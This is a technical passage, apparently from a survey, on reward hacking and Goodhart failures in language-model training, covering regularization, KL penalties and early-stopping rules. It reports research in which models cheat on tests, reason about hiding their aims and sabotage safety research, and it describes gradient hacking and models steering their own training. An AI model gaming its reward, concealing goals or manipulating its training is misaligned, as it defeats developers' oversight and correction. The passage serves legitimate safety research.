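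**Training produces a model that represents the grader and aims to satisfy it.** Such a model is what Turner calls a grader-optimizer. This does meet the definition, if the model really has that aim, because a high score is a different goal from a good summary. It fits Manheim and Garrabrant's formal model of a cobra effect:

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + regulator's metric

The agent then looks for another cause of the metric, one the regulator ignored, and changes it. For the summarizer, that cause might be filler.

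A model that pads its summaries out of habit looks the same in ordinary use as one that pads them to please the grader. One could try to tell them apart by informing the model that a new grader prefers short summaries. A model with only the habit should keep padding until further training changes it, while a model that aims for a high score should shorten its summaries at once. But a model that takes the information as a request for brevity would also shorten them. A better test would put the grader's known preference in conflict with what the user has explicitly asked for.

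**A model with other goals uses its score only as a means to influence its own training.** Manheim and Garrabrant's formal model of Campbell's law describes such a case. The regulator selects on M = V + X as usual. The agent knows this and arranges for its own goal to be served exactly when the error X is positive.

Suppose a summarizer has the goal of promoting a certain product, and mentions it only in summaries that the reward model will overrate. If V and X are independent with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, half of all summaries contain the promotion, but about 96% of those that score above 2 do. When the team selects high-scoring summaries for their quality, it therefore also selects for the promotion. This clearly meets the definition of adversarial Goodhart, but it requires a lot of the model, which must have a goal that lasts across many outputs, knowledge of the grader's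 errors, and some understanding of how the team will use the scores.

Gao and colleagues thought their scaling laws might break down if models became capable of adversarial strategies. A curve fitted to models without adversarial goals provides no information about when that would happen.

### Whether learned cheating spreads

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a connection between cheating on tests and broader hostility to developers' aims. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either through further training on synthetic documents or through its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used in production, choosing ones they knew allowed such cheating.

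The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had expected. At about the same point, its misalignment scores rose sharply on a range of tests, although training had not rewarded any of the behaviour in those tests. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. In a trial as a coding agent on safety research, it tried to undermine the work about 12% of the time.

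Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks, where the model acts through tools over many steps. Three measures worked better: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more diverse, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, which is called inoculation prompting. A one-line prompt change of this kind reduced the final misalignment by 75% to 90%, though the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases.

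The inoculation result is the most informative. The graders had the same flaws and the model exploited them just as much, so the size of the proxy error can't explain the difference. The prompt changed the context in which the model learned to cheat. A natural reading is that pretraining associates forbidden cheating with a certain kind of character, so reinforcing the cheating also strengthens that character's other traits. On this reading, the association is weaker when the prompt permits cheating.

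So exploitation without intent can lead to something that looks more like intent, but it doesn't always. It also doesn't follow that ordinary training commonly has this effect, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and picked environments where cheating worked, to see what would happen.

OpenAI researchers got a milder result when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on records of reward hacking instead of letting it discover the hacks through reinforcement learning. In an appendix to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they report that the resulting model was misaligned 0% of the time on their main measure, the same as a model trained on records without hacking. But an internal feature they associate with a "toxic persona" was more active, which they treat as a possible early warning. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether reinforcement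 learning caused the different results.

Neither experiment shows specifically that a model adopted high scores as a goal. The Anthropic model's stated aims went well beyond its coding grades, and it received no reward for undermining safety research. If its statements reflect goals at all, they fit a model with other goals better than one that aims for high scores.

### Gradient hacking

The most extreme version of the claim that a model can influence its training is gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately shapes the updates to its parameters. Leo Gao's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, published by EleutherAI, examines the idea. In the usual picture, an agent inside a larger network makes the network's output worse whenever the agent's objective is not met. Gradient descent would then serve the agent's objective as it reduces the loss.

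Gao writes the base objective and the agent's objective as functions of the network's parameters. For each setting of the parameters, the base objective gives the loss over all the training data, and the agent's objective gives some other number. He thinks the usual picture, in which the agent modifies the loss landscape, contains some confusions.

One difficulty is that if the loss is a fixed function of the parameters, nothing inside the network can modify it. The agent consists of some of those parameters, so its existence means that training has reached a certain point in the loss landscape, where the slope was already fixed. Gradient descent also acts on the parameters that carry out the sabotage, so it can weaken the mechanism instead of being steered by it.

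A model with two parameters illustrates both possibilities. Let m measure how far the network serves the hidden objective, from 0 to 1, and let s ≥ 0 measure how strongly the network spoils its output when that objective is unmet. Let the loss be

L = s (1 − m)²

The gradient is −2s(1 − m) with respect to m and (1 − m)² with respect to s. Descent therefore raises m, in line with the hidden agent's objective, but also lowers s. With very small steps from m = 0, the result depends on how strong the sabotage is at the start.

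| Initial s | Final m | Final s | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |

With strong sabotage, training fully optimizes the hidden objective before it has removed the mechanism, whereas with weak sabotage it removes the mechanism first. Both runs end with zero loss, so you couldn't tell from the loss alone which had happened.

The example doesn't explain how the sabotage arises. As long as the hidden objective is unmet, any increase in s raises the loss, so training pushes s down from the beginning. A strong mechanism would have to arise as a by-product of something else that training rewards. The example also assumes that serving the hidden objective doesn't hurt performance on the main task. If it did, training would push m down for that reason too. Gradient hacking in this form is possible in theory, but there is no obvious way for ordinary training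 to produce it.

On-policy reinforcement learning weakens one of these assumptions. Gao's notation includes the training data in the objective, but a policy like the summarizer produces its own data. A capable model that knew it was in training could therefore influence the result through its ordinary behaviour, without having to spoil its outputs or represent its own gradients. This possibility deserves more attention than the embedded saboteur because it requires less of the model.

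### Where researchers infer intent

No experiment described here observes a goal directly. In the Anthropic study, researchers observed text in which the model reasoned about hiding its aims, and actions consistent with that text. The aims have to be inferred from this evidence. Language models are trained on many stories about deceptive AI systems, so the model could have been continuing such a story without having any lasting purpose. The match between its text and its actions makes this explanation less plausible but doesn't rule it out, because a model playing a role may also act in character.

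Internal measurements are of limited help. The "toxic persona" feature is a pattern of activation that researchers named after the texts that trigger it. It could be active because the model's character has changed, or just because the model is processing that kind of text.

For padding and similar failures, the damage depends only on what the policy writes, whatever the model's intent. Intent does help predict what happens when the team replaces the grader. A habit learned from the old grader should fade or change, whereas a model that aims for high scores should look for the new grader's errors, and a model with other goals might behave well under any grader that it expects to affect its training. Observing the model under a single grader can't distinguish these cases, and most studies of overoptimization use only one.

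## Whether implicit regularization keeps a policy away from proxy errors

Training algorithms often favour some solutions over others that score equally well on the stated objective. Researchers call this preference implicit regularization. If it kept policies away from the reward model's errors, developers would get some protection from Goodhart failures without adding anything to their training.

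Researchers have described two tendencies in training that might keep a policy away from proxy errors. Gradient descent is slightly biased toward regions where the loss surface is less steep, and reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

### A small charge for steepness

A step of gradient descent follows the slope at the point where the step begins. If the slope changes along the way, the step ends slightly off the smooth path that infinitely many tiny steps would trace. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated the difference. They found that gradient descent with learning rate η stays closer to the smooth path for a modified loss:

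L(θ) + (η/4) ‖∇L(θ)‖²

Here ‖∇L‖² is the sum of the squares of the gradient's components. Training behaves as if the objective included a small charge for steepness.

The term (η/4)‖∇L‖² comes from comparing a step of gradient descent with the smooth path that follows −∇L. Over a time η, the smooth path moves by −η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L, plus smaller terms, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Gradient descent moves by −η∇L only. To match it, a smooth path needs an extra velocity of −(η/2)H∇L, which cancels the second-order term and is the negative gradient of (η/4)‖∇L‖². *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the effect is visible only in comparison with the smooth path, because gradient descent moves by exactly −η∇L by definition.

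In reward training the loss is −J, where J is the average proxy score, so training approximately maximizes

J(θ) − (η/4) ‖∇J(θ)‖²

The reassuring line from the earlier example adds 0.5 points to a summary's score. When a share p of summaries contains it, the slope is 0.5p(1 − p). With a learning rate of 1, the penalty is as follows.

| Share of summaries with the line | Average proxy score | Slope | Implicit charge |
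|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005 | 0.005 | 0.000006 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.0039 |
| 99% | 1.495 | 0.005 | 0.000006 |

The penalty from implicit regularization slows the spread of the line by at most 2.4%, which happens when about a fifth of summaries contain it. Once more than half do, the penalty speeds up the spread slightly. It never reverses the direction of training. The penalty is also no larger for a policy that nearly always writes the line than for one that hardly ever does.

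### What the term can and cannot do

The regularization penalty is proportional to the learning rate, and developers train language models with very small learning rates. At a rate of 0.000003, the figures in the last column would be about 300,000 times smaller. Raising the rate would increase the regularization, but training becomes unstable if the steps are too large. Barrett and Dherin's approximation also holds only for moderate learning rates.

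The implicit penalty on gradient size is zero wherever the gradient is zero. The modified loss therefore has the same global minima as the original, and Barrett and Dherin note that the penalty does not help training escape from a local minimum either. If a policy has settled on an exploit and no small change would improve its proxy score, the penalty does not push it away.

The term can influence which of several equally good solutions training reaches. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model with two parameters, a and b. In a version written as a reward, J = −(1 − ab)²/2, every point where ab = 1 earns the maximum. Starting from a = 2 and b = 0, training with a tiny learning rate ends at about a = 2.06 and b = 0.49. With a learning rate of 0.4, it ends at about a = 1.83 and b = 0.55, where the surrounding surface is flatter. Both solutions have the same proxy score, but the larger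 learning rate produces a worse policy if the true goal, V, increases with a, and a better one if V decreases with a. V does not appear in the term, so the calculation gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

These results assume that every step uses all the data. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extends them to training on small batches, where the penalty applies to the size of each batch's gradient. The penalty can therefore remain where the overall gradient is zero but the individual batches' gradients are not. A fully learned exploit may avoid this penalty too. If the summaries sampled for each post all receive the same top score, none beats the average of the others, so every batch's gradient is zero.

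### Adam may reverse the effect

Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses the second to scale the first. Two settings, β₁ and β₂, determine how far back these averages reach. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, repeated the analysis for this optimizer. For most of training, the implicit term is approximately

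(η/2) [ (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) − (1 + β₂)/(1 − β₂) ] ‖∇L‖₁

where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. With the common settings of 0.9 and 0.999, the bracket equals 19 − 1,999, or −1,980. Because it is negative, training favours steeper regions. Cattaneo and colleagues call this anti-regularization. In their experiments with image classifiers, the models did worse on new images when the predicted effect was stronger.

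That result again assumes that each step uses all the data. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) found that when small batches add noise, a large β₂ may offset the bias towards steepness. Policy gradients are noisy, so this analysis may be closer to the summarizer's case. But neither paper tested reinforcement learning, and it is unclear whether ordinary training of a language model on a reward favours flat regions.

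### From flat optima to accurate reward models

Even if training reliably favored flat regions, this would protect the true goal only if the proxy were more accurate there. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that it is in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They want the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores accurately, without having to keep the policy close to its starting point. Measuring that accuracy directly would require new comparisons throughout training, so they penalize the size of the policy gradient instead.

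The argument starts from the established result that penalizing the gradient leads to flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters hardly lower the average score.

The proof then extends flatness from the policy's parameters to its outputs. At a flat maximum, small changes in the policy's outputs also hardly lower the score, so two similar outputs sampled from the policy will rarely receive very different scores. The proof treats an output as a point in a continuous space, drawn from a normal distribution whose centre the policy controls. It also assumes that the proxy is smooth, so that its slope changes gradually from one output to the next.

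The last step assumes that the true reward is Lipschitz, which means that similar outputs cannot differ in true value by more than a fixed multiple of the distance between them. If the proxy gives two similar outputs very different scores, it must then be wrong about at least one. Let K be the gap in proxy score that counts as large, T the greatest possible difference in true value between two similar outputs, and P the fraction of sampled pairs that are similar but have a proxy gap above K. If K is greater than T, then

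excess loss ≥ 2 (σ(K) − σ(T))² P

where the excess loss is how much worse the proxy predicts preferences than the true reward would. Suppose that 10% of pairs are near-duplicates whose scores differ by more than 2 points, although their true values differ by at most 0.5. The reward model's loss is then at least 0.013 higher than it need be.

This inequality sets a lower bound on the error. Flatness removes one source of error by reducing P, which lowers the bound. But the reward model can still be wrong at a flat maximum, in ways that produce no sharp differences between similar outputs.

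The assumptions also fit language poorly. Text is discrete, so applying them would require a measure of distance that places texts with similar meanings close together. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that even such a measure may fail for mathematics, where changing "42" to "43" can make a correct answer worthless.

### Resetting the reference model

Ackermann and colleagues first tested the idea without adding a gradient penalty. They trained summarizers on the same Reddit task as Stiennon and colleagues, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges. Training included a KL penalty, whose reference model is normally the starting model. In one version, they used reference resets, which replaced the reference model with the current policy every 200 steps. They expected the long stretches between resets to let gradient descent's implicit bias toward flatness take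 effect.

After each reset of the reference model, the gradient grew sharply and then shrank. As it shrank, the reward model's loss on the policy's current summaries also fell. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference model. Results also improved for two of the other three models, while the largest Qwen model stayed about the same (82.0% against 82.5%).

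In theory, k rounds with resets lead to the same final policy as a single round with a KL penalty k times weaker. In practice, the proxy scores were similar but the gold score was clearly higher with resets, so the weaker penalty does not explain the gain and the path that training took made a difference.

The resets worked well in these experiments, but it is less clear that implicit regularization was the reason. In an appendix, Ackermann and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to the KL penalty, which after each reset holds the policy near the good region it just found. They also used Adam with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, settings that the full-batch theory predicts will favor steepness. The experiments therefore do not isolate the effect that Barrett and Dherin described.

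### Adding the penalty explicitly

The more direct test adds the gradient penalty to the objective. Computing the penalty's exact gradient would take a lot of computation, so Ackermann and colleagues estimate it from two ordinary gradients. They compute the policy gradient, move the parameters a small distance along it, compute the gradient again on the same outputs, and divide the change in the gradient by the distance. On one mathematics task, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it takes to generate the outputs.

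Qwen 2.5 models were trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. One was a rule that checked the final answer. The other was a score from 1 to 5 from a judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that could see the correct answer. Both included some reward for correct formatting. The table shows the share of test problems that the trained models actually solved.

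| Model size and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5B, rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5B, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5B, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

In the last row, training on the judge's scores without a penalty left the larger model almost unable to produce correct answers. Ackermann and colleagues describe how policies got undeserved high scores from the judge by adding unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. In the smaller model's run, the gradient began to grow at about the time the exploitation started.

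The run that fell to 1.9% already had whatever implicit regularization ordinary training supplies. It used finite gradient steps, noisy batches and the model's own samples, and none of these prevented the collapse. The implicit penalty from plain gradient descent would also have been weak. At the learning rate of the penalized runs, its coefficient would have been at least 200 times smaller than that of the explicit penalty, though this comparison is rough because the runs used Adam.

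The comparison with the KL penalty is less secure. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either penalty for the mathematics tasks, and they repeated only the 0.5B experiments with different random seeds. They did tune both penalties in a separate test on general instructions, where the 3B model's win rate was 59.2% with the gradient penalty, 52.8% with the KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. They repeated the whole process three times with the 1.5B model, and the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points. Reference resets did best in the repeat with the most accurate reward model.

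Some of their evidence supports the proposed mechanism as well as the method. On the Reddit task, a strong gradient penalty made the reward model more accurate on the policy's outputs than before training, while the KL penalty and resets did not. Another test is harder to reconcile with the theory. In principle, the second gradient should come from fresh outputs, sampled after the parameters have moved, but this gave a best win rate of 53.0%, against 58.4% when they reused the old outputs. They suggest that fresh sampling adds noise, but each figure comes from a single run.

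The paper also reports that accuracy on MATH, a harder set of problems, reached 57.6% with the penalty and 54.8% without it. Without the penalty, accuracy on the hardest types of question fell slightly late in training, which the paper interprets as the policy exploiting the reward by concentrating on easy questions. However, most of that reward came from checking the answer, so the proxy was nearly the same as the goal, and the decline looks more like unstable training than a Goodhart failure.

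### Flat but wrong maxima

Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favour proxy maxima that are flat but incorrect. The penalty could then even cause reward hacking, and a small gradient would be a misleading sign of safety. They did not observe this and know of no proxy with such maxima.

Such proxies may not be rare, though. The reward model from the padding example adds 0.1 points for every token, so one more word of filler barely changes the score, and the error produces no sharp differences. Once every summary has reached the length limit, they all get the same length bonus, and its slope is zero. The checker in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, which accepted any output containing a particular word, is similar. When a policy always writes the word, every output gets full marks, and small changes to the policy's parameters don't affect the score.

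An explicit penalty can still help by stopping an exploit from spreading during training. Suppose training maximizes J − 5(dJ/dθ)², and two habits each start in 1% of summaries. One adds 3 points to the score and the other adds 0.5. The 3-point habit stops spreading at just under 4% of summaries, because beyond that point the penalty would grow faster than the score. The half-point habit spreads to nearly all summaries. The developers get what they wanted if the 3-point habit is a trick that fools the judge and the half-point habit is clear writing, but they get the opposite if the 3-point habit is answering correctly and the half-point habit is padding.

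So the penalty helps when the proxy's errors are steeper than real improvements, as the GSM8K judge's errors apparently were. A reward model's mild, consistent preference for length or agreement probably isn't steeper, so the penalty would offer much less protection against it.

### Staying close to the starting model

On-policy reinforcement learning has another bias, which does not depend on how steep the reward is. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes that, among all the ways to solve a new task, such training tends to find those closest in KL divergence to the original model. The paper studies forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns something new, not reward hacking.

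In one study, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and another model was trained to control a robot arm. For the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better than training on example answers, even without a KL penalty. KL divergence from the starting model predicted forgetting well. A simple curve relating the two explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image task and 71% in the language models.

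Learning from its own samples seems to be what keeps a model close to its starting point. An on-policy method that learned only from its successes behaved much like one that also learned from failures, while a method that used other models' answers moved the model further away.

The theory behind this is simplest when the reward is only pass or fail. Discarding a model's failing outputs and keeping the passing ones in their original proportions gives the always-passing distribution closest to the original in KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest passing policy the model can represent, but they acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet the proof's conditions.

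Staying close to the original model helps prevent forgetting because that model has the abilities developers want to keep. Whether it also helps prevent reward hacking, for example when a checker passes both honest solutions and exploits, depends on what the starting model already does.

| Starting policy | Closest policy that always passes |
|---|---|
| 20% honest solutions, 1% exploits, 79% failures | 95% honest solutions, 5% exploits |
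| 1% honest solutions, 20% exploits, 79% failures | 5% honest solutions, 95% exploits |

The KL divergence from the starting policy is 1.56 nats in both rows. In the second row, a policy that always solved the task honestly would be 4.6 nats away, so a preference for staying close to the starting policy disfavors that policy. This could easily happen on hard tasks, where a model rarely finds a real solution but can readily produce something that looks like one.

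*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) uses the same result as a baseline for how exploits spread. Under this baseline, the share of exploits among accepted outputs should stay the same as in the starting model. Actual training may depart from it because of the rich-get-richer dynamics described earlier. When a model learns each prompt separately, an exploit that starts out more likely than an equally rewarded honest solution increases its lead.

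The summarizer's reward model gives graded scores, so it has no large set of passing summaries, and perhaps only one text gets the highest score. In that case, the closest policy that earns the maximum score always writes that text, even if the score is entirely an error. Closeness only matters among policies with equal scores, so it doesn't protect against an exploit that scores higher than every honest output.

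Even for forgetting, distance from the starting model is only part of the explanation. In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared two training methods that, by a different measure of distance, moved a model's outputs almost equally far. One method kept 83% of the model's earlier performance and the other kept 95%.

### Exploits that start out rare

Closeness to the starting policy is not a reliable protection, because a model that showed no reward hacking before training can still learn it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), the measured rate of reward hacking before reinforcement learning was 0.0% under each of four prompts. After training without regularization, it was 49.8% under the prompt that matched the one used in training. As with the three stock phrases, the exploit may have been too rare before training for the test to sample.

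A small share of reward hacking in earlier training data can also make a model more likely to exploit proxy errors later. *Wrong the Same Way* cites work by Khalifa and colleagues in which a model trained on examples with about 1% reward hacking became prone to hacking in later reinforcement learning.

*SimHack* (2026) found that exploitation did not necessarily take over sooner in policies that began with a higher rate of it. With the starting policy held fixed, the timing still changed markedly with the learning rate, the number of samples and the order of the training tasks.

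## Whether stopping early avoids the decline

Early stopping, unlike implicit regularization, is a deliberate choice. Training passes through thousands of policies, and developers can release any of them. If performance on the true goal peaks partway through a run, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, developers can keep a policy from near the peak. This works only if the policy improves on the true goal before it learns to exploit the proxy, and only if someone can tell when the peak has passed.

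### The order in which training learns

A quadratic loss is the simplest case in which one can calculate what training learns first. Suppose the loss is a sum of separate terms, ½λ(θ − θ*)², one for each direction in parameter space. Here θ* is the best value in that direction, and the curvature λ measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of it. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, θ changes at the rate

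dθ/dt = −λ(θ − θ*)

Starting from zero, the solution is

θ(t) = θ* (1 − exp(−λt))

After time t, training has therefore covered a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of the distance to the best value. At t = 5, this is 99% for a direction with curvature 1 but only 5% for one with curvature 0.01, which takes a hundred times as long to cover the same fraction.

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compare this with ridge regression, which fits a linear model with an explicit penalty on large parameters. A ridge penalty of strength 1/t fits a fraction λ/(λ + 1/t) of each direction, or 83% and 5% in the example. They prove that the expected error from stopping at time t is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression. Stopping early therefore acts much like a penalty that falls mainly on the slow directions. (Gao and colleagues noticed a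 similar resemblance between early stopping and a KL penalty.)

In linear regression, estimates are less reliable along the directions that training learns slowly, because the data vary little along them and noise has more effect. Along a direction with a curvature of 0.01, the noise variance of the full fit is 100 times what it is along one with a curvature of 1. A reward model's errors follow no such rule, so training may learn an exploit slowly or quickly.

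Suppose a summarizer can learn to write clearly, which adds 1 point of true value, and to pad its summaries, which subtracts 2. The proxy rewards both, and the summarizer learns each along a separate direction.

| | True value at t = 5 | At t = 50 | At t = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear writing has curvature 1, padding 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.21 | −0.99 |
| Padding has curvature 1, clear writing 0.01 | −1.94 | −1.61 | −1.01 |

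In the first row, stopping at t = 5 keeps nearly all of the benefit. In the second row, the best choice would be not to train at all. Stopping at t = 5 there gives the worst of the three results, because the summarizer has learned to pad but has hardly begun to write clearly.

A policy's average score is not a quadratic function, so these numbers are only a guide. In policy-gradient training, how quickly a behavior becomes more common depends on how often the policy already produces it and how many extra points it earns. Early stopping should protect best against exploits that are rare at first, such as the combination of three stock phrases. It should do little against padding, which the policy can increase from the first batch.

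A fixed number of steps is also a poor stopping rule. *SimHack* reports that the step at which hacking becomes dominant varies substantially between runs of the same training recipe, so a limit that was safe in one run may come too late in the next. Its simulator learns from a handful of smaller runs and predicts a distribution for when hacking will become dominant. Using the simulator to reorder the training tasks allowed 96.6% more training without hacking.

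### Policies as points in a polytope

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) derived a stopping rule with a guarantee in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a policy by its visit counts (how often it takes each action in each state), with later steps counting for less. A reward function assigns a number to each state-action pair, so it is a vector of the same length as the visit counts. A policy's expected reward is the dot product of the two vectors. The visit counts of all policies fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy.

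With one post and three possible summaries, A, B and C, the visit counts are the probabilities of writing each summary, and the polytope is a triangle. Let the proxy scores be 2, 1 and 0, and the true values 1, 2 and 0. Suppose the policy starts with equal probabilities and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. It first shifts probability from C to A. When C's probability reaches zero, the policy is at an edge of the triangle and can raise the proxy further only by shifting probability from B to A.

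| Probabilities of A, B and C | Proxy U | True goal V |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (start) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 (edge) | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 1, 0, 0 (corner) | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The true goal's value rises until the path reaches the boundary. The proxy itself does not change there, but the boundary turns the path in a direction that lowers the true goal's value.

Karwowski and colleagues measure how far apart two rewards are by their projected angle. They first remove the part of each reward vector that affects all policies equally, which in this example means subtracting its average. That leaves (1, 0, −1) for the proxy and (0, 1, −1) for the true goal, which are 60 degrees apart. An angle of zero means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

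The normalized drop height measures the decline. It is the highest true reward reached at any optimization strength minus the true reward at full strength, with true reward rescaled so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the example, the rescaled values are 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5, so the drop is 0.17.

A better proxy can avoid the drop. If it scored A at 1.4 and B at 1.6, the angle would be 23 degrees and the path would end at B, the best summary under the true reward. In larger problems the path meets one boundary after another and turns at each. After each turn the proxy rises more slowly and the true reward may start to fall, so Karwowski and colleagues expect declines to become more likely as optimization continues.

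### How often the drop occurs

The experiments tested for drops in four kinds of small decision process: square grids, grids with a cliff that the agent can slip off, processes with random transitions between up to 512 states, and tree-shaped processes. Each process had a true reward and a second reward, both drawn at random, and ten proxies made by blending the two in varying proportions. This gave 30,400 data points, and 19.3% of the experiments showed a drop.

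That figure depends on how the rewards were generated, so it doesn't estimate how often a reward model fitted to human comparisons would fail. The pattern across experiments is more useful. Larger angles went with larger drops, and closer proxies tended to peak later, though neither relationship was strong.

None of these experiments trained a neural network by gradient descent. Karwowski and colleagues used value iteration, which works from a complete table of states instead of samples. They varied the optimization strength by changing a regularization setting that controls how random the policy is. They solved the problem again at each setting, so each point on their curves is a finished solution rather than a stage in a training run.

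Turner's objection to theorems about value iteration also applies here, because a network that learns from its own samples may never find an exploit that value iteration is certain to find. It may also learn an exploit before it learns anything useful, as in the second row of the padding table. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to follow roughly the path of steepest ascent, but these experiments did not test this expectation on neural networks.

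### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Suppose the team knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. The rule, Corollary 1 in the paper, is to stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

[J(πᵢ₊₁) − J(πᵢ)] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin(θ) ‖MU‖

Here J is the expected proxy reward, η is the vector of visit counts, and MU is the proxy vector after projection. The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance the policy moves. Once it falls below the threshold, the next step would lower at least one of the true rewards the team considers possible. If the left side only decreases during training, as it does under steepest ascent, the rule picks the policy on the path with the best worst-case true reward.

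In the three-summary example, MU has length 1.41 and θ is 60 degrees, so the threshold is 1.22. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance until the policy reaches the edge, then 0.71 per unit along it, which is below the threshold. The rule therefore stops the policy at the edge, where the true goal peaks.

With the better proxy, the gain along the edge is 0.14, below the threshold of 0.49, so the rule again stops at the edge. The true value there is 1.53, and continuing would have raised it to 2. The rule stops anyway because the true goal could have been one under which A scores higher, since such a goal also lies within 23 degrees of this proxy.

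The rule removed the drop in every experiment, but stopping so cautiously lost on average between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. The average loss was largest in the cliff grids and smallest in the random processes, where the median loss was only about 0.1% and a minority of runs with large losses accounted for most of the average.

An appendix to the paper fits a line relating this loss to the size of the drop that the rule prevented. Among runs that would have shown a drop, the line implies that stopping early raised the final true reward only if the drop would have exceeded about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Small drops were much more common than large ones. The rule therefore makes sense mainly where any decline would be unacceptable, and Karwowski and colleagues recommend it for that use.

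Whether stopping early avoids the decline also depends on θ, the bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the bound is too large, the rule stops sooner than necessary but still avoids the decline. If it is too small, the decline can be as bad as with no stopping. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expensive evaluations such as expert judgement. They also describe a version that collects more information about the true reward whenever the rule would stop, improves the proxy and then continues. They prove that this version reaches the best policy if the improvements eventually shrink the angle to zero.

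Applying any of this to a summarizer would be difficult. Its visit counts have a separate entry for every possible partial summary and next token, so a team could only estimate them roughly from samples.

### Stopping on a second proxy

In practice, teams watch a second measurement that is not part of the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends human judgments on held-out examples, among other checks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends stopping if the reward model's score keeps rising while the win rate against the starting model stalls for 200 steps or more. It then recommends returning to the last clean checkpoint, strengthening the KL penalty, and adding the exploit to the reward model's training data as a bad example.

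Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, made such a measurement while training Qwen3 models to answer medical and science questions. A cheap judge model gave the reward by checking each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded each model's answers to a separate set of questions. They did not use the stronger judge for the reward because it cost 20 times as much per token. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap judge's score kept rising, to 72%.

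The proposed remedy leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion is always worth points. On science questions, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. But ordinary training had reached 67.5% at its peak. If the stronger judge's scores are accurate, stopping ordinary training near that peak would have gained more than the remedy did.

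The stronger judge's score is also a proxy, W = V + Y, where Y is its error. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest W is best-of-n selection applied to policies instead of summaries. A run of 600 steps with a check every 20 steps offers only 30 candidates, so this selection puts far less pressure on W than training puts on U. It still has a regressional effect. If ten checkpoints near the peak are equally good and each evaluation has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner's score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The pressure grows if a team tries many training recipes and keeps the one with the highest W.

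How well W works depends less on the size of its error than on whether it rewards the same exploit. In the first row of the padding table, the summarizer learns to write clearly long before it learns to pad. The best time to stop is t = 3.95, when the true value is 0.90. A second judge that counted only a tenth of padding's true harm would give its highest score at t = 6.3, when the true value is still 0.88. If the judge gave padding even slight credit, its scores would keep rising until the end of the run, when the true value is about −1.

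Yang and colleagues also defend their method by arguing that a judge with a constant bias shifts the whole curve up or down but cannot change its shape. They acknowledge that this does not rule out a judge whose errors change with the policy.

### Stopping signals tested on language models

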